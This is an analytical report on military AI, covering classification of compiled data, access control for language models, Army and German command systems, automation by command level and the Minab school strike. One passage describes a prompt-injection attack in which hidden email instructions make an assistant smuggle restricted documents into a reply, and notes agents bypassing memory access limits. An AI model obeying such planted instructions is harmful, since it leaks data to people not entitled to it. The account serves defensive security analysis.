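Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a new association or relationship that needs protection. Only officials with the proper authority may make the initial decision that something is secret. Government employees without that authority who produce something they think is secret must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This process is workable for an occasional report, but if software flagged a thousand summaries a day, 30,000 could be waiting after 30 days.

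Most grading is easier because the author can copy the grade from the sources. Under the same order, a person who summarises classified documents must carry their markings forward, list the sources and attach a name or personal identifier to the decision. Software could probably copy markings and list sources more reliably than a tired clerk, but it can't take responsibility for the result, so the force still has to name an officer to do that.

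*ACE* (2025), a security design for apps built around language models, uses a general version of this copying rule, in which inputs "contaminate" an output and the output must then follow a stricter access policy. If software combines a Secret report releasable to Britain and Poland with a Confidential one releasable to Poland and Norway, the result is Secret and releasable only to Poland, because it takes the higher grade and only the countries on both lists.

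If the software applies this rule to the battalion's three unclassified records, it labels the result unclassified, even though the result reveals the deployment. Comparing the input labels can't solve the aggregation problem, because none of them reflects what the records reveal together.

The copying rule can also make a product too secret to be useful. If a brigade's map draws on 500 reports and one of them is Top Secret and for Americans only, the whole map takes on both restrictions, and the company commanders who need it can't see it. The executive order calls for putting the sensitive part in a separate addendum where practicable. Software could similarly produce two maps, but the companies' version would omit whatever the Top Secret report revealed, which might be a tank unit across the river.

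A reasonable approach would be to list dangerous combinations of facts in advance. American agencies already write classification guides, which a senior official approves. A guide could state that a unit's name together with its departure date and destination is Secret, and software could hold back any output containing all three until an officer had checked it. This would miss combinations nobody had thought of. The order also tells officials in significant doubt between two grades to choose the lower one. That is a sensible check on people who over-classify, but it seems a risky default for software that compiles thousands of records.

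### Labels, access checks and logs

The usual technical remedy is to attach the access rules to each item of data, so that they still apply when the item moves to another network. In NATO, standardisation agreement (STANAG) 4774 sets the format of a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 covers how to bind the label to the data. According to NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), the aim is to keep this binding consistent throughout the data's life, so that partners who share the data can trust one another.

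Isode (2026), which sells military messaging software, explains in a white paper how data is labelled. The sender first chooses a label. One example, which follows the policy of a multinational trial held in 2025, grades the item Secret and names Australia as the country that may receive it. The label also identifies the policy that defines these terms and gives a creation date and a review date nine years later. The sender's software can then add a digital signature covering both the label and the data, and the recipient's software can use this signature to check that nobody has altered either. Different parts of one document can have different labels.

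When somebody requests the item, the server compares the item's label with that person's clearance under the policy. In this example, the server would refuse an officer who holds a Secret clearance but is not cleared for material releasable to Australia. A gateway between two networks makes a similar check and passes only items whose labels are on its approved list. The system should log who requested what and whether they received it, so that investigators can trace a leak.

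The signature shows that nobody has changed the label, but not that the label was right, since a hurried officer may have just picked "Secret" from a menu. The check also compares a label with a clearance, and Isode points out that labels generally can't be compared with each other, so the check doesn't determine how to label a summary of five documents. Adoption is also incomplete, and Isode's paper describes a mixture of existing and planned products.

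### What happens when a language model reads the data

Labels on documents can't control who learns their contents once a force trains a language model on them. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and nobody can attach a separate label to what each document contributed. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can lose its internal access limits in this way. If it trains a model on personnel files and lets everyone use it, an employee with no right to those files may learn what is in them, perhaps by accident, because the model may repeat or paraphrase the text.

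Filtering the answers doesn't reliably prevent this. A filter can search for patterns such as identity numbers, but it can't detect whether an answer came from a document that the user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence a model, reduces leakage without eliminating it. It also works poorly when hundreds of related records describe the same secret. According to Bhatt and colleagues, protecting them all together would make the model too inaccurate to use.

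Bhatt and colleagues propose that a person may use a model only if they may read every sensitive document used to train it. Suppose 500 people in a headquarters may read logistics files, and 40 of them may also read intercepts. Only those 40 may use a model trained on both, but all 500 may use one trained on logistics files alone. Adding restricted data to a model can therefore reduce the number of people who may use it. To apply the rule, a force has to know who can use each model, and GovCIO Media reports that US Strategic Command is still setting up a registry for this. Bhatt and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which sells a product based on their method, but the case for the rule doesn't depend on that product.

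A force can avoid much of the problem by keeping restricted documents out of training and having software look them up when somebody asks a question, which is called retrieval. The software first checks the user's rights, then gives the model only the documents that the user may read. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) applies such a check to an assistant's stored memories, and its protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. However, the check also withholds some facts that everyone in a conversation already knows.

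The check has to cover everyone in the exchange, including whoever receives the answer. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob sends Alice an email containing hidden instructions. Alice's assistant then retrieves documents that only she may read and hides their contents in a harmless-looking reply. The attack can succeed even if people review both emails. An officer who used an assistant to answer messages from an ally would face the same danger.

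AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks, can also leak secrets because they often save notes for later. A note taken from a Secret document for one officer could turn up in an answer to another. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory system with built-in access limits and found that agents could get around some of them by requesting a record by its identifier. The developers have since closed that gap. *GateMem* (2026) tested a range of agents that share memory among several users and found a persistent conflict between giving useful answers, respecting access limits and forgetting deleted information. It concluded that the agents were far from reliable enough for shared use in institutions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that if somebody loses access or withdraws a report, the deletion must also reach every copy and summary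 that other agents have made.

Even perfect retrieval checks would not solve the aggregation problem. *Permit* (2026) warns that a model can reveal what the access rules were meant to protect by recombining information or drawing inferences from it. For example, a clerk who is allowed to read fuel, leave and rail records passes every check, but can then ask the model to work out from those records where the battalion is going.

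### The US Army's September 2025 memo

The US Army found that an early version of its battlefield network lacked some of these controls. The network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and its applications use a shared source of data. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in an internal memo. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, quotes the memo's main complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing".

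According to the memo, any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Anduril, the defence company leading the project, replied that the memo was out of date and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Its partner Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone the teams had fixed many problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity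 Risks*, makes a stronger claim than Garciga did.

These replies are more convincing about faulty code than about access. A company can repair an application in days, but controlling access requires somebody to label the data and record each user's rights. In October 2025, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees networks on the Army staff, still described data labelling and access based on user attributes as goals, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

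NGC2 has since grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials say that the Army scans each application before and during use, and that monitoring tools recently quarantined one that was behaving oddly. This is a clear improvement on hosting unassessed software, but scans for faulty or hostile code wouldn't stop an authorised user from opening a file he has no need to read.

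The Army is confident enough to continue. In June 2026 it put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, with Palantir as a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032 (US Government Accountability Office, *Army Modernization*, 2026).

### Why Germany ruled out Maven

Vice Admiral Daum has refused to let industry staff into the national database, which rules out Palantir's Maven Smart System for now. His refusal in effect applies the need-to-know principle, because an engineer who maintains a database can often reach everything in it without needing any of it for military work. Data labels offer little protection against someone who administers the server that checks them.

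Daum is also concerned about sovereignty, meaning that Germany should control the system itself. Buschhaus and Stenglin give the example of Ukraine, which used satellite reconnaissance from a company owned by Elon Musk. The service suddenly stopped working properly, and Russian drones hit Ukrainian cities because Ukraine could no longer intercept them. Frank Sauer, a lecturer at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, told them that Musk could in effect blackmail Ukraine because he controls access to the technology.

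The comparison with Maven is imperfect because a satellite operator can cut off a customer at once, whereas software on German servers might keep running for some time after its supplier withdrew. How long would depend on the contract and on whether German staff could maintain the software without the supplier's updates.

NATO already uses Maven in its situation centres, and the main argument for it is that it is mature. Christoph Markson, who heads Palantir's defence business in Europe, told Buschhaus and Stenglin that AI can often quickly make targeting choices that a human analyst would find difficult and slow. Good performance doesn't address the fear of depending on Palantir. To do that, the company would have to show that Germany could run the system without Palantir's staff, keep using it after a dispute and move the data to another product. Rejecting Maven also has a drawback, since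 Germany doesn't expect its alternative to be in full service until 2028.

A German or European supplier would reduce Germany's exposure to decisions made in Washington, but its engineers would still want access to the database, and it could still get into a dispute with its customer. Just Security reports that the United States had such a dispute with an American company, Anthropic, after integrating the company's Claude model into classified military systems. Contract terms on access and maintenance therefore matter as well as the supplier's nationality.

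Even if the Bundeswehr doesn't use Maven, German data can still enter the system. If a German brigade reports to a NATO headquarters that uses Maven, staff there may load its reports into it. Germany can restrict this with releasability markings, but keeping a report out of Maven could also keep it from the allied commander who needs it.

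## Why might the answer differ between a company, a headquarters and a ministry?

A force must decide which data its software may read, and then whose decisions the output may influence. A company commander, a corps staff and a defence minister who receive the same drone report differ in how long they can wait before acting, how often they have faced a similar situation, and how much harm a mistake would do.

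### Five differences between the levels

The table below gives rough estimates for a large land war. Brigades and divisions fall somewhere between the company and the corps.

| | Company | Corps or theatre headquarters | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | Seconds to hours | Hours to days | Days to years, apart from rare emergencies |
| **Similar past cases** | Many every week | Some exercises and a few campaigns | Hardly any |
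| **Detail of the data** | Single weapons, walls and ditches | Units shown as symbols with strength figures | National totals and estimates of intent |
| **Clarity of the goal** | Usually one task, such as holding a wood until six | Several efforts that compete for the same troops | Ministers, allies and voters may disagree about it |
| **Reach of an error** | From one person to the whole company | Thousands of soldiers and days of fighting | The whole country, perhaps for years |

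The level of detail determines what planning software can calculate. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a South Korean design for software that would draft and compare battle plans. A company or battalion fights in a small area with few types of weapon, so the software could model each weapon separately. For a division or corps, it would model whole companies and battalions. At the operational level, it would divide the map into squares or hexagons and give each unit a combat power index, a single number that sums up its weapons and branch.

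Suppose a tank battalion has a combat power index of 80 and an infantry battalion has 50. The software would predict that the tanks win, even if their fuel trucks were stuck behind a broken bridge, unless somebody had lowered the 80. A company commander can check the software's map by sending a soldier to look at a wall it shows, but nobody can check a combat power index by looking. Operational plans are therefore simpler to compute than a detailed model of every soldier, but harder to check.

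Park and colleagues propose automating planning from start to finish, but they leave out strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics. Their design therefore does not extend to the ministry. They report no tests of the design.

Goals also become less clear higher up the chain of command. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, explains that a tactical unit concentrates on one task, while an operational headquarters has to balance several efforts. Reinforcing one may bring local success but exhaust the force before it reaches its main aim, while waiting saves strength but gives up the initiative. The headquarters also works with allies, other ministries and aid organisations, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

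Options can be much easier to compare at lower levels of command. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a report for Danish defence officials, reproduces a Palantir sales demonstration with three options for attacking one fictional target. An F-16 would take 18 minutes and eight people, rocket artillery seven minutes and four people, and a ground team two and a quarter hours and nine people. An officer can easily compare these figures because all three options are meant to destroy the same target. A minister choosing between calling up reservists and continuing to negotiate has no common measure for comparing the two.

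The levels are partly a convention. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Western doctrine adopted a separate operational level only in the 1980s, and critics say this reflected institutional belief more than a general truth. A force that writes its rules by level should therefore expect cases that don't fit, such as a company that opens fire across a border.

### The argument for less automation towards the top

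The usual view is that automation should decrease as decisions move up the chain of command. People build and test software on past cases, and a company supplies far more of these than a ministry does. An army could test a vehicle detector against thousands of confirmed sightings in a month. It couldn't do the same for software that predicts whether a neighbouring country will back down or attack in response to a mobilisation.

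Someone also has to define what counts as a good result for the software, which is difficult when a cabinet disagrees about the aims of the war, and a ministry usually gains little from saving an hour.

Studies of operational planning give this view some support. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues evaluated AI-enabled concepts for such planning under a British defence research project, and called it *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* in their title. Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe unease among planners whose plans still lack coherence and a shared direction despite better tools and more data. This is professional opinion, which is weaker evidence than a trial. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, argue the opposite, that groups of cooperating AI agents can redefine how commanders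 design campaigns.

Lack of testing is also a problem at lower levels of command. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. A program that predicts where a shell will land has a sound basis at any level, but one that predicts whether an enemy platoon will retreat may be as poorly tested as one that predicts a campaign. There is at least a better chance of collecting the cases needed to test predictions about platoons.

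The argument also leaves out the routine work of senior headquarters. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, one of the alliance's two strategic commands, receives hundreds of letters and documents a day. A program called AI FELIX reads them, recommends who should get each one and predicts whether the command needs to act on it. According to NATO figures quoted by Trabucco and Larsen, the software takes 27 seconds per document and a person takes five to ten minutes. At those rates, 300 documents would take the software a little over two hours and a person 25 to 50 hours.

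NATO calls the results of its automatic letter routing highly accurate, though the published description gives no error rate. This work is done at the very top of the military chain, yet it looks like a good candidate for automation because there are many cases, the goal is clear and anyone who gets the wrong letter can send it back. Automatic forecasting and choosing should become less common towards the top, which is a narrower claim than the usual one that automation in general should.

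### The argument for less automation at the bottom

During the Iraq war in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. Trabucco and Larsen write that its algorithms had misclassified the aircraft's manoeuvre as a missile attack. Cases like this support the opposite view, that automation is most dangerous at the lowest levels because its output can kill within seconds. A theatre headquarters, by contrast, mostly produces advice, which many people discuss before anyone acts on it.

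Lower levels of command also have less time to check information. Trabucco and Larsen distinguish deliberate targeting, in which staff study and approve a known target in advance, from dynamic targeting, in which the target appears too late for such preparation. The legal duties are the same, but in dynamic targeting people often have to act on information they can't confirm. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders will tend to follow software's recommendations without further scrutiny as their confidence in it grows, especially when they are rushed.

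Discussion at the top of the chain of command is a weaker safeguard when everyone relies on the same information. If twelve people discuss a map with a serious error on it, and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing, the chance that all twelve miss it is only about 7 percent if they have separate sources of information. That chance stays near 80 percent if they all depend on the same map and would notice the same clue or none. A dozen advisers who have read the same machine summary are closer to the second situation.

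A force can also send dangerous decisions upward, so that software finds a target at one level of command and someone at a higher level approves it. Under the Israeli protocol that Trabucco and Larsen describe, a high-ranking officer must approve an attack that the software proposes on a building or other fixed object, and the chief of staff or his deputy must approve an attack on an individual. Sorting approvals by what is at stake makes more sense than sorting them by where the data came from. Press reports of near-automatic approvals suggest that practice in Gaza was much looser than the protocol.

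A force could accept both arguments, because they concern different stages of processing. The argument about the top of the chain of command concerns interpreting data and choosing what to do, where there are too few past cases to show whether the software is right. The argument about the bottom mainly concerns carrying out decisions, where nobody has time to correct a mistake. A force that accepted both would let a company's software detect vehicles and warn soldiers but restrict automatic firing, and it would let a ministry's software sort letters and add up fuel but not forecast an enemy's decisions.

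On that reading, the middle of the chain of command is the most promising place for software that recommends actions. A brigade or corps has a staff that can examine the options, and it repeats many tasks often enough to learn how well the software does them. Trabucco and Larsen reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They recommend that Denmark and its neighbours promote AI decision support at the joint operational and higher tactical levels because they think it depends heavily on the local context.

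The Danish army has started somewhat lower. According to an officer whom Trabucco and Larsen interviewed, its project aims to speed up the writing of orders at brigade and battalion, following existing doctrine. The army has given firms access to plans and orders from its exercises so that they can develop the software. Drafting orders is a sensible first task because an experienced officer can check whether a draft follows doctrine. It is harder to tell from exercise papers whether the plan would work against a real enemy.

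### Weighing delay against error

Commanders have long made rough trade-offs between delay and error. Colin Powell, the American general, held that a commander needs at least 40 percent of the relevant information before deciding, but will probably be too late if he waits for more than 70 percent. Nobody can measure those percentages, so the rule is a warning against both haste and delay.

A slightly more formal rule can show why the right answer differs between levels. It is only an illustration, and all the figures are invented. Automate a step if

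delay avoided × cost of delay per minute > extra error rate × loss from an error

The extra error rate is the machine's error rate minus that of the staff it replaces. If staff make the wrong choice in 3 percent of cases and the machine does in 8 percent, the extra error rate is 5 percentage points.

| | Benefit of speed | Expected cost of extra errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rocket defence** | 1 minute × 100 = 100 | 5% × 500 = 25 | Automate |
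| **Rocket defence with friendly aircraft nearby** | 1 minute × 100 = 100 | 5% × 10,000 = 500 | Don't automate |
| **Ordering a mobilisation** | 60 minutes × 1 = 60 | 5% × 100,000 = 5,000 | Don't automate |

Every minute matters when a rocket is in flight, and launching an interceptor by mistake may waste only the interceptor. For mobilisation, automatic processing saves an hour in this example, but that matters little when calling up reservists takes days, and a wrong order could frighten a neighbouring country into war.

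The Patriot's mistake shows why rocket defence needs two entries. When a mistaken launch could kill a friendly crew, the loss is higher and the answer changes, even though the unit, radar and software are the same. With the other figures unchanged, the answer changes when the loss reaches 2,000. Permission to fire automatically should therefore depend on conditions such as who is flying nearby, as well as on the level of command. In their 2024 paper, Probasco and colleagues similarly recommend that commanders set criteria for using decision-support software and tighten or withdraw permission as circumstances change, much as they already do with rules of engagement.

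The rule is to automate least where a mistake would be most serious. In the basic rocket example, automation is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 20 percentage points to the error rate. For mobilisation the limit is 0.06 points, or 6 cases in 10,000. An army could be 95 percent confident of meeting the first limit after 14 realistic trials without a mistake. The same confidence about the second would take about 5,000 mobilisations without a mistake, and no country has ever had that many.

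The "5 percent" for mobilisation is therefore a guess, though it looks like a measurement. Simulations can run 5,000 mobilisations overnight, but the foreign governments in them behave as the programmers assumed. Nobody knows the human error rate either. Staffs and cabinets have made terrible decisions about mobilisation, but the few historical cases differ too much to yield a percentage. A machine might do better. The case for leaving the decision to people is that nobody can find out in advance whether it would, and that a government can be held to account for its choice.

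Treating every minute of delay as equally harmful is another simplification. A minute's delay may be disastrous before a rocket lands but does no further harm afterwards. Losing an hour may be harmless on the first day of a crisis, but it would be damaging once enemy troops had crossed the border. Nuclear attack warning is the extreme case, since it can leave a head of government only minutes to decide.

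Besides automation, armies can save time by preparing options in advance. Trabucco and Larsen report that in December 2023 the US First Army announced a plan to use AI in large mobilisations. Simulations would explore millions of scenarios beforehand, so that the software could quickly recommend the best three or four options for a commander to choose from. Most of the thinking would then take place in peacetime, when time is not short and people can argue about the assumptions. The danger is that a commander under pressure would pick from a list prepared for a different crisis.

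### What mission command means

Software that moves information between levels can change who makes a decision. The comparison so far has left this out by treating each level as a separate user of the software.

Most Western armies aspire to mission command, a style of leadership in which the superior says what a unit must achieve and why, and the subordinate chooses the means. Suppose a battalion orders a company to keep the enemy off a bridge until dawn so that the brigade can withdraw across it. If the company commander finds that every approach runs through a narrow cutting, he can block the cutting instead of defending the bridge itself, and he doesn't need to ask first because he knows what the order is for.

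NATO's definition of mission command calls for clear, central intent and decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* insists that only the intent should be central. Some officers describe mission command as central planning or control with decentralised execution. The article considers this description almost meaningless, because even the Russian army, whose orders prescribe the means in detail, leaves execution to subordinates.

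Mission command goes back to Prussian reforms in the 19th century. According to the article, the generals adopted it mainly because armies had become too spread out and too fast for one headquarters to direct. If it was a remedy for poor communications, good communications could make it unnecessary. In 1996, an American officer was already predicting that digital equipment would end it.

The article argues for keeping mission command and says commanders should adjust how far they centralise control. They might control the opening of a large joint campaign tightly, then give subordinates more freedom as the fighting becomes confused. That sounds reasonable, but a general would have to give back control when he is likely to be most anxious and has a screen in front of him that seems to show everything.

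### A general who can watch a platoon

AI makes it easier for a general to direct small units because it can search hundreds of video feeds for him. The commander of a division with 200 platoons would need nearly 17 hours to give each one five minutes. In practice he would intervene with the few that software flagged, so the software's settings would help determine which lieutenants he called.

The lieutenant may know things the video doesn't show, for example that his soldiers haven't slept for two days or that there are civilians in the cellar. He may also learn to wait for instructions. The French army has seen centralising digital tools slow or discourage subordinates' initiative, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*.

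Software that writes orders could have a similar effect without any video. A staff officer with an hour to write an order has to let the people who receive it decide most of how to carry it out. If a program can produce forty pages in a minute, he no longer has to be brief. Park and colleagues also propose having a language model read the superior's order and work out the implied tasks, which are things a unit must do without being told. Under mission command, working these out is a large part of the subordinate's job. If every battalion uses the same model for it, their commanders may all make the same choices, even if they are free in theory to make different ones.

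One precaution is to limit how far raw data travels. A corps could receive tracks and unit positions by default, but have to request a platoon's video and give a reason. This would be a small burden and would leave a record of how often senior officers watch a platoon directly. There should be exceptions, since a general has good reason to watch a patrol whose next shot could widen the war.

### A platoon that knows what headquarters knows

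The same technology can move decisions down the chain of command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that small units will carry software that analyses sensor data on the spot, so they can act faster than the enemy and without instructions from above. It also suggests that cyberattacks and contested radio frequencies may favour such tools, because a platoon can keep using them when it loses contact with headquarters.

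Suppose a platoon leader's tablet shows that an enemy column will reach a road junction in 20 minutes and that no friendly unit is closer than his. In the past only the brigade would have known this. The lieutenant can now set an ambush on his own initiative, and he may stop the column. But the brigade may have left the junction open on purpose, to draw the column into range of its artillery. The tablet gives him the brigade's information but not its intentions, and under mission command he needs both. An alert sent down the chain of command should therefore include the part of the plan it affects, when secrecy allows.

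Somebody also has to choose which data to send down the chain. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* points out that field units naturally send large amounts of data upward, while the data they get back has to be timely and selective. Whoever decides what is selected influences what a platoon will do, even without giving it an order. Mission command therefore depends on the settings for data moving down the chain as well as up.

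Power can also shift within a single headquarters. In a hypothetical scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army website, an AI agent has trained for years with the commander of a battlegroup, a mixed force of 600 to 1,200 soldiers with a staff of ten to fifteen. The commander has perhaps known his intelligence officer, a young captain, for a few weeks. When the captain and the agent disagree about what the enemy will do, the commander will probably trust the agent, and in time the staff may have little say in decisions. The commander may also spend less time at the front, because the agent needs computing power and a radio link that the enemy could detect.

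In this thought experiment, if the commander is killed, his successor must either discard the agent's years of learning or take advice from a program with better information about the battlegroup than he has. If he defers to it, the agent is in effect in command. A rule that only sets the highest level the agent's output may reach wouldn't prevent this, because the output need never leave the battlegroup's headquarters.

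## Can human review catch what the machine gets wrong?

General Freuding's promise that a human will always take the decision protects people only if that human can tell when the software is wrong. Reviewers who see only what the software shows them, have a minute to look and can't easily refuse will approve nearly everything, so an army can keep the promise and still attack the wrong building.

The United States appears to have done this on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, when a missile destroyed a primary school in Minab. American headquarters were using AI to prepare strikes, and procedure required people to vet and approve every target. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

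### What happened at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that used to belong to the base. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, that show a wall appearing between the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. The school also got its own entrances, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The school also had a website.

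There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school. Just Security reports that fragments matched a Tomahawk, a cruise missile fired by US Navy ships, and that no other country in the war is known to have any. A video shows one hitting the neighbouring base the same day. A US official told the Washington Post that the initial inquiry pointed to the American military and that the probable cause was an intelligence error about the target. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he wasn't certain, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

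The number of explosions and the death toll also remain unsettled. A father waiting outside for his two sons told the Post he heard three or four explosions, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* mentions two missiles. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

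When the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack in July, the US government had not directly accepted blame or released any findings. In October, according to The Straits Times, the report had been nearly complete for months, but senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

### How a school stayed on the target list

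The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy locations, and each entry has an agency that is supposed to keep it current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was probably responsible for the school's entry. If it wasn't clear which of them was responsible, each may have relied on the other to update it.

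CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two people briefed on the preliminary findings, who said that Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA information. How the database labeled the building is less clear. One of the Post's sources said that officials had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but couldn't say whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it.

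The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN reporting, reports that a separate surveillance tool detected the changes, but that this finding never reached the database either. The two accounts may describe the same observation.

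If these accounts are right, human review caught the mistake at least six years before the strike, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised the concern. He didn't describe what revalidation involved, but a reviewer who only reread the database entry would have repeated the error each time.

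Senior commanders had one more chance to stop the strike that hit the school. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the software staff used to develop targets correctly warned that some of the intelligence was badly out of date, but commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, including this one. Two of his sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

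### What part AI played

Maven suggested targets for the campaign, ranked them by importance and issued coordinates, according to the Washington Post. It worked with Anthropic's Claude model. Military Times reports that Claude helped rank the targets and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

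None of this shows that Maven proposed the school as a target. The United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site wasn't already on one. Staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and another of the Post's sources didn't know whether the school was among them. The New Indian Express concludes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

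People disagree about how much the software was to blame. According to Military Times, former military officials said humans were at fault for feeding old data into Maven. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. But Pentagon investigators reportedly listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. According to Outlook India, Central Command's staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence.

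These positions are compatible. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to follow bad advice. Less obviously, it can lead them not to look for a problem because the software hasn't flagged one. If the staff expected Maven to find old data, and Palantir never agreed to make it do so, everyone could have believed that somebody else was checking, even if the software didn't malfunction.

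That explanation is harder to reconcile with Cohen's. Either the staff had warnings and senior commanders ignored them, or the staff trusted the software to produce warnings that never came. Both could have happened, in different programs or at different headquarters. Ignored warnings call for a rule about who may override one, whereas missing warnings call for someone to build the check and tell users exactly what it covers. The unpublished report presumably shows which problem mattered more, which is a practical reason to release it, apart from the question of blame.

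It is also unclear who approved the target. Legal advisers normally review a proposed target, and a three-star commander (a lieutenant general or vice admiral) usually approves it, or someone more senior does if the target is sensitive. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. Military Times reported later that month that the lawmakers had no official explanation.

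### Why approval may not amount to control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, and that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, none representing the armed forces. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre.

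Such testimony is an argument rather than a measurement, but the reporting on Minab supports it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A human may well have made the final decision to strike the school in Minab.

Some proposed safeguards have the same weakness. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) covers a bill on AI weapons. Representative Don Beyer argued in support of the bill that machines must never have the power to kill people on their own initiative. That principle addresses weapons that select and attack targets without anyone's approval. It would not have stopped the strike on the school if people approved the target in the usual way.

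David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. He told Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that the standard should be whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". This is a better test than a signature, provided that people can actually exercise that judgment. An officer who sees only a pair of coordinates, the word "factory" and a high priority score has formal control of the decision but very little information on which to base it.

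### How long a reviewer has

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He did not specify which steps now take seconds. Software that finds a building in the archive within seconds gives reviewers more time to look at it, but if an officer approves the building within seconds, nobody has reviewed it.

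According to Just Security, American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That was ten times as many as they could process before Maven. In a sworn declaration that Schogol quotes, Stanley gave a figure of 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. A single officer who had to review every target would have to work at these rates. The intervals are not actual review times, because many people can work in parallel and staffs prepare a large share of the targets before a war.

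Whether reviewers have enough time depends mainly on how many there are. Suppose a careful check takes 30 minutes, long enough to look at recent images, search for the site on public maps and read the notes on file. A thousand targets then need 500 hours of work, or about 63 people each working one eight-hour shift. With only 20 reviewers, each target gets less than ten minutes in the same shift. Employing 63 reviewers is plausible in a war that uses thousands of missiles, but forces buy such software partly to reduce their staffs.

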